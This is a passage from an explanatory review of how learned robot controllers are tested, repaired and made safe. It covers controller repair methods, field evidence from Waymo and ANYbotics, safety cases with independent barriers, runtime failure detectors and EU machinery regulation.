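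4. The forward check resumes from the first step that the changes could affect. The algorithm finishes when the set of reachable states stops growing or the check reaches its time limit without a failure.

Suppose a robot is 11 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. Each second it either keeps its speed or brakes, and braking lowers its speed by 2 metres per second over that second. The faulty controller never brakes. After one second the robot is 7 metres away, and after two it is 3 metres away. The forward check fails there, because another second at full speed would take the robot into the wall. Braking there is too late, since the robot would still cover 3 metres and hit the wall at 2 metres per second. The backward search returns to 7 metres. If the robot brakes there, it will be 4 metres away at 2 metres per second, and either action is safe for the next second.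 The forward check then continues and shows that the robot must brake again at 2 metres, which stops it 1 metre from the wall.

The changes become a patch that runs beside the controller. When the robot's state falls in a repaired cell, the patch adds a stored correction to the output. In all other cells, it leaves the output unchanged. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns is safe within the model for the period checked, and that the algorithm always terminates. The algorithm also finds a repair if one exists among the actions it tries, provided the reachability calculation is precise enough to confirm it and the solver doesn't run out of time.

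ReachECO repaired all five learned cruise controllers it was tested on and proved them safe for unlimited time. Before the repair, the controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs each. Afterward, none crashed in another 1,000 runs. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, partly because they no longer incurred the 2,000-point penalty for each crash. In these tests, the algorithm was given the exact set of losing states in advance. It also repaired all five without that information when full braking was the only alternative action it had to consider.

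The table compares ReachECO with other repairs on the same task. "Outputs changed" is the share of states in which the repaired controller gives a different command. The average change is measured on the command scale, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Repair | Losing states given | Proved safe | Outputs changed | Average change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 | 2 s |
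| ReachECO, full braking only | No | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 | 19 s |
| Retraining, same kind of controller | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 | 25 s |
| Retraining, ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 | 1,760 s |
| Local patch, ordinary network | Yes | Could not check | 1.2% | 0.003 | 88 s |
| STLGym, ordinary network | No | No | 41.4% | 0.151 | 47 s |

STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the margin, here the shortest distance to the car ahead so far in the run. Kresse's team did five training runs and tested the controller at ten points in each. At all 50 points, the controller still crashed from some starting states close to the point where braking could no longer prevent a crash, and in some training runs the reward fell substantially. All five training runs started from the same ordinary network, not from the five controllers that ReachECO repaired, so the comparison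 also reflects the different kinds of controller. The ordinary network was one of the safer controllers at the start, crashing in 12.7% of runs.

ReachECO has so far worked only on small problems. The cruise-control system has two state variables, and the other two examples have four. The backward search becomes slow when the robot has to act many steps before the violation. With starting distances up to 30 metres and 11 alternative actions, recording losing states cut the average repair time from 163 seconds to 29. With distances up to 100 metres, the algorithm couldn't handle 11 alternatives without the exact losing states. A VLA has no grid of cells with fixed actions, so the method can't repair one.

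### When a fix breaks something else

A repair causes a regression if it makes the controller fail where it used to succeed. Retraining can cause one because the controller uses the same weights in every situation. In the table, retraining the kind of controller that ReachECO repaired changed the commands in almost every state, even though half of each training batch was safe examples with their original actions. Retraining the ordinary network changed them in almost half of the states. Many of these changes may be harmless, and the count includes differences as small as a millionth. But results from tests run before the repair may not hold for the repaired controller.

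An exact patch keeps more of the earlier test results valid. If the simulator has no randomness, a run that never entered a repaired cell will be identical with the patched controller, so its result still holds. The developer has to repeat the runs that did enter a repaired cell, because the new action may lead the robot to states it had not reached before, where the original controller still chooses the actions and may choose badly.

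A small patch can also affect many runs. One of the team's spacecraft controllers broke its speed limit in 24% of simulated runs from the starting region. ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Most of the changed cells were near the dock, where every successful run ends.

The local patch in the table changed even fewer outputs, but the available verification tool couldn't handle the patched network, so the repair wasn't proven safe. Wang's team changed only the software around the VLA. Tests of single subtasks are still valid if they use the VLA alone, but the complete robot needs new tests because the new tools change where the VLA starts and when it acts.

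A controller that fails in one situation probably makes similar mistakes in nearby situations, and a narrow patch that preserves the rest of its behaviour leaves those mistakes in place. Retraining may correct them, but it may also introduce new ones elsewhere.

### What a passed rerun shows

After the repair, the developer repeats the test that failed. Suppose the rover left the track in 40% of its full drives before the repair. One clean drive afterwards would be weak evidence that the repair worked, since 60% of drives were already clean. If the repair had no effect, the chance of a streak of clean drives would fall below 5% only at six in a row. If a shortened test failed 96% of the time before the repair, a single clean run would meet the same threshold, which is another reason to shorten the test first.

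The tests that the controller passed before the repair need repeating too, but they can easily miss a regression. If the repair makes the controller fail in 1% of the situations it used to handle, 50 old tests chosen at random from all the situations it used to handle will miss the problem 61% of the time.

Repeated repairs can also overfit the test suite. If a developer keeps changing the controller until every known failure disappears, it will pass the suite whether the changes corrected the underlying faults or only the recorded examples. For the same reason, a search guided by the old controller's weaknesses may find no failures in the repaired one. The developer therefore needs to run a new search against the repaired controller and test it in situations that were not used in the repair.

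Two of the studies tested whether a repair helped beyond the failures used to design it. Wang and colleagues finalized their design and then tested it on 100 new runs with different scenes and object positions. The robot succeeded in 49% of them, compared with 18% for the original system, so the improvement wasn't limited to the runs the team had studied. The tasks were the same, so these runs don't show how the robot would handle a new task. Agia used the demonstrations that CUPID had selected for a small controller to retrain the much larger π0, and its performance improved too. This suggests CUPID had found real faults in the demonstrations, because none of the failures used to select them came from π0.

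## Evidence from developers and from robots in service

Research teams set up most of the tests described so far. Whether their methods matter in practice depends on how developers test robots, which faults appear in real robot software, and what happens when robots are in service. The public evidence is uneven. Robotaxis have a record of hundreds of millions of miles, while most other robots have hardly any public record.

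### What researchers publish about testing

For their survey of 247 papers, Chur and colleagues searched a publication database for "robot" and "test" in titles and abstracts, which returned 21,068 papers. Filtering by title left 705, filtering by abstract left 249, and further exclusions left 198. The team then added 49 papers by hand, mainly on testing topics that the search had missed. When pairs of reviewers separately judged 60 titles, they agreed on only half, so at that stage the team excluded just the papers that clearly did not belong. Reviewers agreed on 71% of 160 abstracts.

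The survey counts 43 papers on simulation. Physical testing appears under two headings, with 13 papers on real-world testing and 41 on field-based testing, which means testing a robot in the place where it will work. Together, these two groups contain about as many papers as the simulation group, or more, depending on how far they overlap.

Other gaps are clearer. Only 26 papers deal with test levels (whether a test covers a single function, several connected components or the whole robot), and just three of those are about unit tests. Five papers cover test activities such as planning tests and evaluating results. Chur and colleagues found no papers on boundary value analysis, a standard technique that tests values on either side of a limit. Their robot waiter has a speed limit of 0.8 metres per second, so a tester could command speeds of 0.79 and then 0.81.

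These are counts of publications, and a company that runs unit tests every night has little reason to write a paper about them. The survey shows that developers will find little published guidance on unit tests, but it doesn't show that they skip them.

### Bugs outside the learned model

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, studied bugs in robots that use learned models to perceive, plan or act. They searched 6,813 issue reports and code proposals, along with 17,127 code changes, from 80 open-source projects, nine of them commercial, that can run on physical robots. They kept 885 bugs that had a harmful effect and that they could either reproduce or see in a recording. Pairs of researchers then classified each bug by symptom, cause and affected module.

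Only 118 of the bugs (13%) had causes specific to this kind of robot, and only 67 (8%) came from the learned models, which the study calls the AI agent. The most common cause was a variable with a wrong or missing value (174 bugs), followed by faulty access checks (165) and misuse of a programming interface (124).

Ordinary programming errors also caused most of the symptoms that seem typical of learned robots. The table groups the study's 18 causes into those specific to learned robots and those found in any software.

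| Symptom | Bugs | Robot-specific cause | Traditional cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crash | 170 | 14 | 156 |
| Unreliable output from the AI agent | 104 | 25 | 79 |
| Abnormal movement, e.g., a jittering arm | 89 | 2 | 87 |
| Conflict or collision, simulated or real | 42 | 7 | 35 |

When an arm jittered in this sample, the cause was nearly always conventional code rather than the learned policy. Code review and unit tests can catch many such errors, so these older methods remain useful.

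But the sample leaves out many failures of learned controllers. If a policy drops one cup in ten, nobody can point to a mistaken line of code, and the owner may never file a bug report. The 92% is a share of reported and reproducible bugs, and learned models probably account for a larger share of failures in service than of those bugs. Another 230 of the bugs (26%) affected simulation functions. These could invalidate the tests a robot had passed, though they would not directly make it misbehave once deployed.

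### A failure search inside a company

ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) adapts Surrealist, a falsification tool originally for drones, to test how ANYmal avoids obstacles. Surrealist starts from a simple simulated scene, such as two boxes with a gap between them. It then moves, resizes and turns the obstacles to make the robot pass closer to them. The study treats the navigation algorithms as black boxes, so its results concern navigation software whether learned or hand-written.

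In a pilot, the tool generated 429 scenes to expose weaknesses in an experimental algorithm, Exp-Nav-A. The robot reached its goal in 40.3% of them. In 42.2%, a separate safety function stopped it because a collision was imminent. Gaps narrower than 1.5 metres caused most of the problems. The robot sometimes entered too close to an obstacle and triggered the stop, and sometimes avoided a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

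A second algorithm, Exp-Nav-B, succeeded in 71.2% of the same scenes. The comparison favoured Exp-Nav-B because the search had selected those scenes to make the first algorithm fail. The team therefore generated 422 scenes intended to make Exp-Nav-B fail, and it still succeeded in 68.3% of them. Khatiri and colleagues interpret the small drop as a sign that the search adapts to each algorithm's weaknesses. But chance could easily explain a difference of 2.9 percentage points, and in one of the five types of scene, Exp-Nav-B did better on the tests designed against it.

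ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its current navigation software and four candidates for the next release. The company keeps the results confidential, so the public evidence is mainly a survey of eight engineers. All eight rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Their average rating for the gap between simulation and reality was 4.5, on a scale where 5 meant no concern. Their reservations were that the simulation lacked sensor noise and moving obstacles, and that its boxes and cylinders were simpler than real industrial equipment.

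That confidence contrasts with the LeoRover experiment, where a successful run in simulation poorly predicted how the real rover would behave. The rover's network worked directly from camera images. ANYmal's navigation software instead receives a processed description of the robot's surroundings, which Khatiri and colleagues consider one reason why the gap between simulation and reality is manageable for navigation.

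Eight engineers from one company are a small and unusual sample. Five knew the tool only from presentations and discussions, and colleagues of theirs had helped to shape it. Even if the eight had been chosen at random from all robot engineers, eight out of eight favourable answers would show with 95% confidence only that at least 69% of robot engineers would agree. One of the eight said they had never seen a failure that Surrealist had not already produced. But field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, and the developers had to ask for simulated scenes that targeted those failures.

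### Waymo's driverless miles

The largest body of field evidence on an autonomous machine with learned parts comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

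| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human rates come from police records, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company raised the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

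The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to the company's own figure.

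The results for single cities depend more on the method. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS also counted less serious crashes and covered an earlier period. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

### The freeway restriction and the recalls

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Two events led to the decision (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it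 to slow it. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of a recall over construction zones. Its recall report, filed in June, described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. The company later resumed the service, and the DMV concluded after the November incident that the earlier corrections had not worked. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Later that month, Carscoops reported two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

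Before the cars can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for a decision.

### How a good record and a ban can both be justified

Waymo's crash figures and the restriction concern different roads. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction is relative to human driving on city streets only.

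The two also use different pass criteria. A car that drives through a closed work zone without touching anything is not included in a count of injury crashes, just as a robot arm can break a safety rule and still finish its task. Three entries without an injury don't show that such entries are harmless, because even if the three were independent, the upper bound on the chance of injury would be 63%.

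An average over millions of miles can also hide a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one mile in 100,000 passes through a closed work zone, and that the cars cause an injury crash once in every 1,000 of those miles. The cars would then be more than 250 times as dangerous in work zones as the average human driver is on ordinary streets. But these crashes would add only 0.01 to Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

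Failures in a fleet can also be linked, because cars running the same software may all misread a row of cones in the same way, while human drivers would vary. This may be why three cars entered the same closure, although the reports don't establish the cause. Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so linked failures would make the true uncertainty larger than they indicate.

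The repeated entries after an attempted fix were more relevant to a regulator deciding about freeways than a low injury rate on city streets was. The decision removed one set of operating conditions and left the others in place, which fits both kinds of evidence.

### Selection, reporting and software changes

Field data don't depend on assumptions about what real roads are like, but the operator chooses where the machine works. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's record comes from urban roads the company had already mapped. Waymo notes that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, and that it can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Weighting by location removes part of the selection effect, but it can't show how the cars would perform in a snowy city where they have never driven.

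Differences in reporting can distort the comparison in either direction. IIHS estimates that about half of human crashes go unreported. Companies with driverless cars have to report theirs, and until 2025 they had to include trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies, IIHS judged only 22% serious enough for a typical police report. Comparing all 736 with police records would have made the automated cars' crash rate look more than four times as high as counting only that 22%.

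Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figure must also count vehicles. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so if the human figure counted crashes instead, Waymo's relative crash rate would look nearly twice as high as it should.

Software changes are a harder problem, because the 271.3 million miles come from many releases and the overall crash record can look good even if the newest release has introduced a fault. Suppose a new release has driven 5 million miles. At the average human rate, it would have caused about one serious-injury crash, but there would still be a 35% chance of none. The absence of such crashes therefore wouldn't show that the release is safer than a human driver. Waymo acknowledges that its crash record doesn't settle whether a release is safe enough, and makes that decision separately for each one before putting it into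 service.

An operator could publish results by software version and type of road. Each figure would then cover fewer miles, but the results would show whether a problem had appeared after an update.

### Robots without a public record

Other robotaxi companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Cruise might have crashed more often per mile or just driven many more miles.

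No comparable public record of hours worked, interventions and injuries appears to exist for factory arms, humanoids and legged robots with learned controllers. Without the hours worked, injury reports can't be used to calculate an injury rate. Records from conventional factory arms would be a poor substitute, since many of those arms repeat programmed movements behind fences, where a person is rarely within reach. A company may also have useful test results but keep them private, as ANYbotics does.

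The available results for humanoids are closer to trials than to service records. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate measures how often the robot completed its task in a more demanding setting than a laboratory, but it doesn't measure injuries or how long the robot could work without help.

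The true rate could be as low as 82% if the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 independent attempts, but only as low as about 95% if it came from 960 in 1,000. Even if the rate is exactly 96%, a robot that handles one part a minute will fail about once every 25 minutes. A dropped part that the robot can pick up again delays work by a few seconds, but one that jams the line could stop production.

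## Safety cases, runtime protection and legal requirements

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A robot maker may have benchmark scores, physical trials, a proof about the brakes and a year of service records. The safety case connects this evidence to the decision about whether a particular robot can work beside particular people.

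### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the arm stops before it can touch anyone who walks up to it". Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a record of 300 successful emergency stops in 300 tests. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to show that the tests included the ways people actually approach the arm, and that the arm stops quickly enough as well as reliably.

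Engineers developed safety cases for industries such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Lee and colleagues point out that systems in these industries follow precise specifications, so a safety case usually stays valid until the next design change. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the company that uses it. A safety case for a learned controller therefore has to name the exact version it covers.

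The evidence also has to concern harm. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, accept robustness results as safety evidence only when they relate to reducing hazards or stopping failures from spreading. For example, a robustness result showing that an arm still picks up cups in dim light belongs in the safety case only if a missed grasp could hurt someone, such as when the cups hold boiling water.

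In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that follows written instructions. They listed nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. In separate branches of the safety case, they argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but they specify that it runs in the CARLA driving simulator, so the claim doesn't extend to real streets.

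### A small safety case for a mobile arm

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hazard log with a row for every intolerable hazard. Each row records how the harm could happen, what prevents it, which test provides evidence that this works, who is responsible, and which changes require a reassessment. One of the paper's examples is a person unexpectedly stepping in while a robot arm is handing something over.

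Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm brings parts to workbenches, and a VLA controls both the wheels and the arm. The details and numbers here are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone steps within reach of the moving arm and it hits them |
| Claim | The arm stops before the person can touch it |
| Independent barrier | A laser scanner triggers a safety-rated stop when anyone comes within 1 metre of the arm's reach |
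| Test evidence | The longest stop took 0.3 seconds, at full speed with the heaviest part, and the stop worked in 300 of 300 staged entries |
| Remaining assumption | People approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, and the scanner can detect their legs |
| Reopen the case if | The scanner, brakes, top speed or room layout changes |

"Safety-rated" means that the stop's hardware and software meet a stated standard of dependability. The VLA can't override it. The argument has to show that 1 metre is enough, and a simplified version of the usual calculation is

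S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + c

where v_h is the speed of the person and v_r that of the arm, t_r the time before braking starts, t_s the time the arm then takes to stop, b the distance it covers while braking, and c an allowance for measurement error. With v_h = 1.6 m/s, v_r = 1 m/s, t_r = 0.1 s, t_s = 0.3 s, b = 0.15 m and c = 0.1 m, the required distance is 0.99 metres. If a separate limit held the arm to 0.25 metres per second and it braked equally hard, 0.41 metres would be enough, so people could work much closer to it.

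The stop didn't fail in any of the 300 tests, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If people step within range 20 times a day, the tests alone can't rule out an average of one failed stop every five days. The manufacturer would need further evidence, such as reliability data for the scanner and the brakes.

The remaining assumption is the weakest part of the safety case. Someone leaning across a workbench can put their head within the arm's reach while the bench hides their legs from the scanner. Because the assumption is written down, a reviewer can notice this problem and ask for a second sensor or a lower speed near the benches.

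### The share of hazards with an independent barrier

The argument above doesn't depend on how well the VLA performs. Yang and colleagues propose counting how many critical hazards have a barrier of this kind, one that works without relying on the learned controller:

share = critical hazards with an independent barrier / all critical hazards

For the mobile arm, suppose the risk assessment finds five critical hazards.

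| Critical hazard | What prevents the harm | Independent barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits someone who steps within reach | Scanner and safety-rated stop | Yes |
| The base drives into someone | Scanner and safety-rated stop | Yes |
| The arm crushes a hand against a bench | Force limit in the motor drives | Yes |
| The arm drops a heavy part on someone's foot | The VLA's grip | No |
| The arm holds out a blade edge first | The VLA's choice of grasp | No |

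The share is 3/5, or 60%. It would rise to 80% if the manufacturer added an interlock that kept the gripper closed until the part rested on a surface.

The count is useful mainly because it shows which evidence depends on the controller. Retraining the VLA could invalidate the evidence for the last two hazards. Most of the evidence for the first three remains valid, as long as something outside the VLA enforces the top speed of 1 metre per second used in the distance calculation.

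Yang and colleagues warn that the share doesn't measure the remaining risk and isn't a threshold for certification. It gives every hazard the same weight and depends on how the analyst divides them up. If the analyst logged the arm hitting someone from the front, left and right as three hazards, the share would rise from 60% to 71% without any change to the robot.

The share also ignores how good the barriers are. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety systems at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that an independent barrier can still fail too often or act too late. Barriers can also fail together. If two barriers protect against the same hazard and fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and a shared fault disables both with probability q_c, the chance that neither works is approximately

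q ≈ q₁q₂ + q_c

when all three are small. Suppose the robot also had a touch-sensitive bumper, and the scanner and bumper each failed once in 100 uses. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. A fault in a shared power supply that occurred once in 1,000 uses would make the combined failure rate 11 times higher. Using different sensors, signal paths and power sources reduces this problem. In the example, the same scanner also serves two of the three protected hazards, so a dirty lens could remove both barriers at once.

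### Limits that act whatever the controller does

Runtime protection acts while the robot is working. One kind enforces limits that the learned controller can't change, such as a maximum speed or force, or stops the robot when someone comes too close. Another kind, a safety filter, is software that checks each command and rejects the unsafe ones. Both limit the possible harm even when nobody knows why the controller is making errors.

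In a simplex architecture, the learned controller normally drives the robot, but a simple, trusted controller takes over before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer be kept safe. For example, a mobile base with a top speed of 1 metre per second needs up to 0.25 metres to stop if its trusted controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the system checks whether to switch every 0.1 seconds, the base can travel another 0.1 metres between checks. The trusted controller must therefore take over when a stationary obstacle is within 0.35 metres, plus an allowance for sensor error.

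An engineer can prove this with two variables, distance and speed, but current tools can't verify the VLA itself. The proof still assumes that the measured distance is right and that the brakes work.

Limits also reduce performance. In the ANYbotics pilot, the collision stop ended 42.2% of the simulated runs before the robot reached its goal. A manufacturer may be tempted to loosen a limit that interrupts work so often, but would then have to redo the calculations in the argument that depends on it.

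### When stopping causes harm

An immediate stop is usually safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that it can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A walking robot that loses power mid-step falls over and may land on the person it stopped to avoid. An arm that has trapped someone's hand may keep pressing on it if the brakes lock.

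Such a robot needs a safe way to come to rest, for example by lowering itself to the ground, and it has to keep working until it gets there. If the mobile arm stood on two legs and the learned controller also balanced it, the two barriers that use the safety-rated stop would depend on that controller. Only the force limit would remain independent, and the share of independent barriers would fall from 60% to 20%.

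Moving to a supposedly safer place can be worse than stopping. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian across a street. The car's perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over was meant to reduce the risk, but it depended on the same perception software that had failed.

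### Detectors that judge whether a run is failing

The other kind of runtime protection is a learned failure detector, which estimates from the robot's behaviour whether a run is going wrong. Agia describes one, Sentinel, that combines two methods.

The first checks whether the controller keeps changing its mind. The controllers in these experiments carry out only the first few actions of each chunk before predicting the next, so consecutive chunks overlap in time. For each prediction, the monitor samples many possible chunks and measures how much the overlapping parts of the old and new distributions differ. The running total is

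η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

where each D is the difference between two consecutive predictions. An alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of known successful runs stayed below. Comparing distributions matters because a controller may have two good ways around an obstacle, and two single samples could differ for that reason alone.

A robot can also fail consistently, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. The second method therefore gives video of the run to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is making progress. In the table, "missed" is the share of failed runs without an alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of successful runs with an alarm.

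| Test | Method | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | Consistency of actions | 1% | 6% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Video model | 23% | 9% |
| Closing a box, simulated | Both (Sentinel) | 0% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | Consistency of actions | 20% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | Video model | 10% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair, physical robot | Both (Sentinel) | 0% | 10% |

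The failures in the simulated test were mostly erratic movements, which the consistency check is well suited to detect. In other simulated tests, where the robot mostly failed without moving erratically, that check missed 56% of failures and Sentinel missed 7%.

The physical results come from only ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%. The false alarms would also be a nuisance. If a robot succeeded in 95 of 100 jobs, a detector with these rates would raise five correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

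The threshold comes with a guarantee about false alarms from the consistency check, but the guarantee holds only if successful runs after deployment resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Sentinel has no guarantee about missed failures, which would require examples of failures. Agia also says Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they happen, not predict them. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover about 22 metres. That is too slow to replace the scanner, though the video model can still stop a robot from spending an hour on a task it can't complete.

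Detectors that look for unfamiliar images can raise alarms even when the robot is succeeding. In the simulated box test, one such detector raised an alarm in every successful run with boxes unlike those in the training data, so a robot with that monitor could never benefit from its ability to handle new objects.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector for longer tasks. It uses a world model, a network trained on video to predict what should happen after the robot's next actions. A second network reads the sequence of predictions and gives a failure score at each step. Its training needs only the final result of each run, not the moment when it went wrong.

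The paper gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. This was 0.94 on a set of simulated tabletop tasks, 0.80 on longer ones and 0.78 on household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps. The rates of misses and false alarms together add up to

2 × (1 − balanced accuracy)

or 12, 40 and 44 percentage points. For the household tasks, the team set the threshold to allow a false alarm in up to 20% of successful runs. If the rate really was 20%, the detector missed about 24% of the failures. The team also chose the threshold settings that gave the best results in cross-validation, so performance on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

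On physical robots, detectors trained and tested on the same controller had AUC scores from 0.79 to 0.93 across four controllers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector trained on π0.5 transferred well to a simpler controller called ACT, with an AUC of 0.94 and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. A detector trained on ACT did hardly better than guessing on π0.5, with an AUC of 0.56 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes that ACT doesn't, and that the detector misclassifies these recoveries as failures.

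Replacing or retraining a controller can therefore invalidate its failure detector as well as its test results. Sentinel's consistency check also takes its input directly from the controller, so it wouldn't count as an independent barrier. Both detectors are designed to recognise failed tasks, not injuries, so an arm could knock someone's elbow and then deliver its part without triggering an alarm.

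### Keeping the case valid after release

A safety case can weaken while every test still passes, so Yang and colleagues propose recording how far each result is from its limit. In their hypothetical example, a robot may take unsafe actions in at most 1% of runs and must react within 100 milliseconds in 99% of its control cycles. At release, 4 unsafe runs out of 1,500 give an upper bound of 0.61% on the rate of unsafe runs, and the reaction time is 60 milliseconds. Later, 10 out of 2,000 give a bound of 0.85%, and the reaction time is 88 milliseconds. The robot still meets both limits, but by smaller margins. The rise in unsafe runs is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a decline because it could be due to chance.

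A success rate can miss such changes. In another of their examples, a camera update leaves task success at 96% but lengthens the reaction time from 72 to 128 milliseconds. If the mobile arm's stop depended on that camera, the arm and an approaching person would move 15 centimetres closer together during the extra delay.

For updates, Yang and colleagues recommend first running the new version without letting it control the robot, then releasing it to a few robots. The operator compares it with the old version in every important situation and uses limits set beforehand to decide whether to keep it or roll it back.

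### Third-party assessment under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries still give 14 January, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the EU miscalculated that date and corrected it within days of publishing the regulation.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of product that always need third-party assessment. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components and built-in machine systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". According to Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation*, manufacturers of products on a second high-risk list need third-party assessment only if they haven't fully applied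 the harmonised standards.

Under the Regulation, a safety function serves a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. The mobile arm's laser scanner performs a safety function without using machine learning. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognised people, the network would perform a safety function, and third-party assessment could become compulsory. The VLA only carries parts, so it appears to fall outside these two categories. But if the manufacturer's safety case relies on the VLA to hold blades by the edge and offer the handle, an assessor could argue that it performs a safety function too.

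The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or it could also cover networks whose weights no longer change, which include most learned controllers in use. Intertek (2025) argues that the wider reading is right because the unpredictability comes from learned behaviour itself, whenever the learning happened. Intertek sells AI assurance services and would gain customers if this view prevailed.

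The wording gives some support to the narrow reading, because "self-evolving" would be redundant beside "machine learning" if all machine learning were self-evolving. A fixed network is also easier to assess because it does not change after testing. But it can still fail in conditions nobody tested, and a learned person detector that overlooks someone is dangerous whether or not it is still learning. Baker McKenzie (2025) reported that the European Commission was preparing guidance on the Regulation, expected in 2026. Without an authoritative answer, a manufacturer that skips third-party assessment because its network is fixed takes a legal risk.

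The Regulation calls a change after sale a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned retraining of the VLA may therefore not count, even though it invalidates earlier tests. Yang and colleagues recommend a broader engineering practice, in which any change to the model means re-examining the evidence that depends on it.

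### What Regulation 2026/1744 changed

AI in machinery was due to come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

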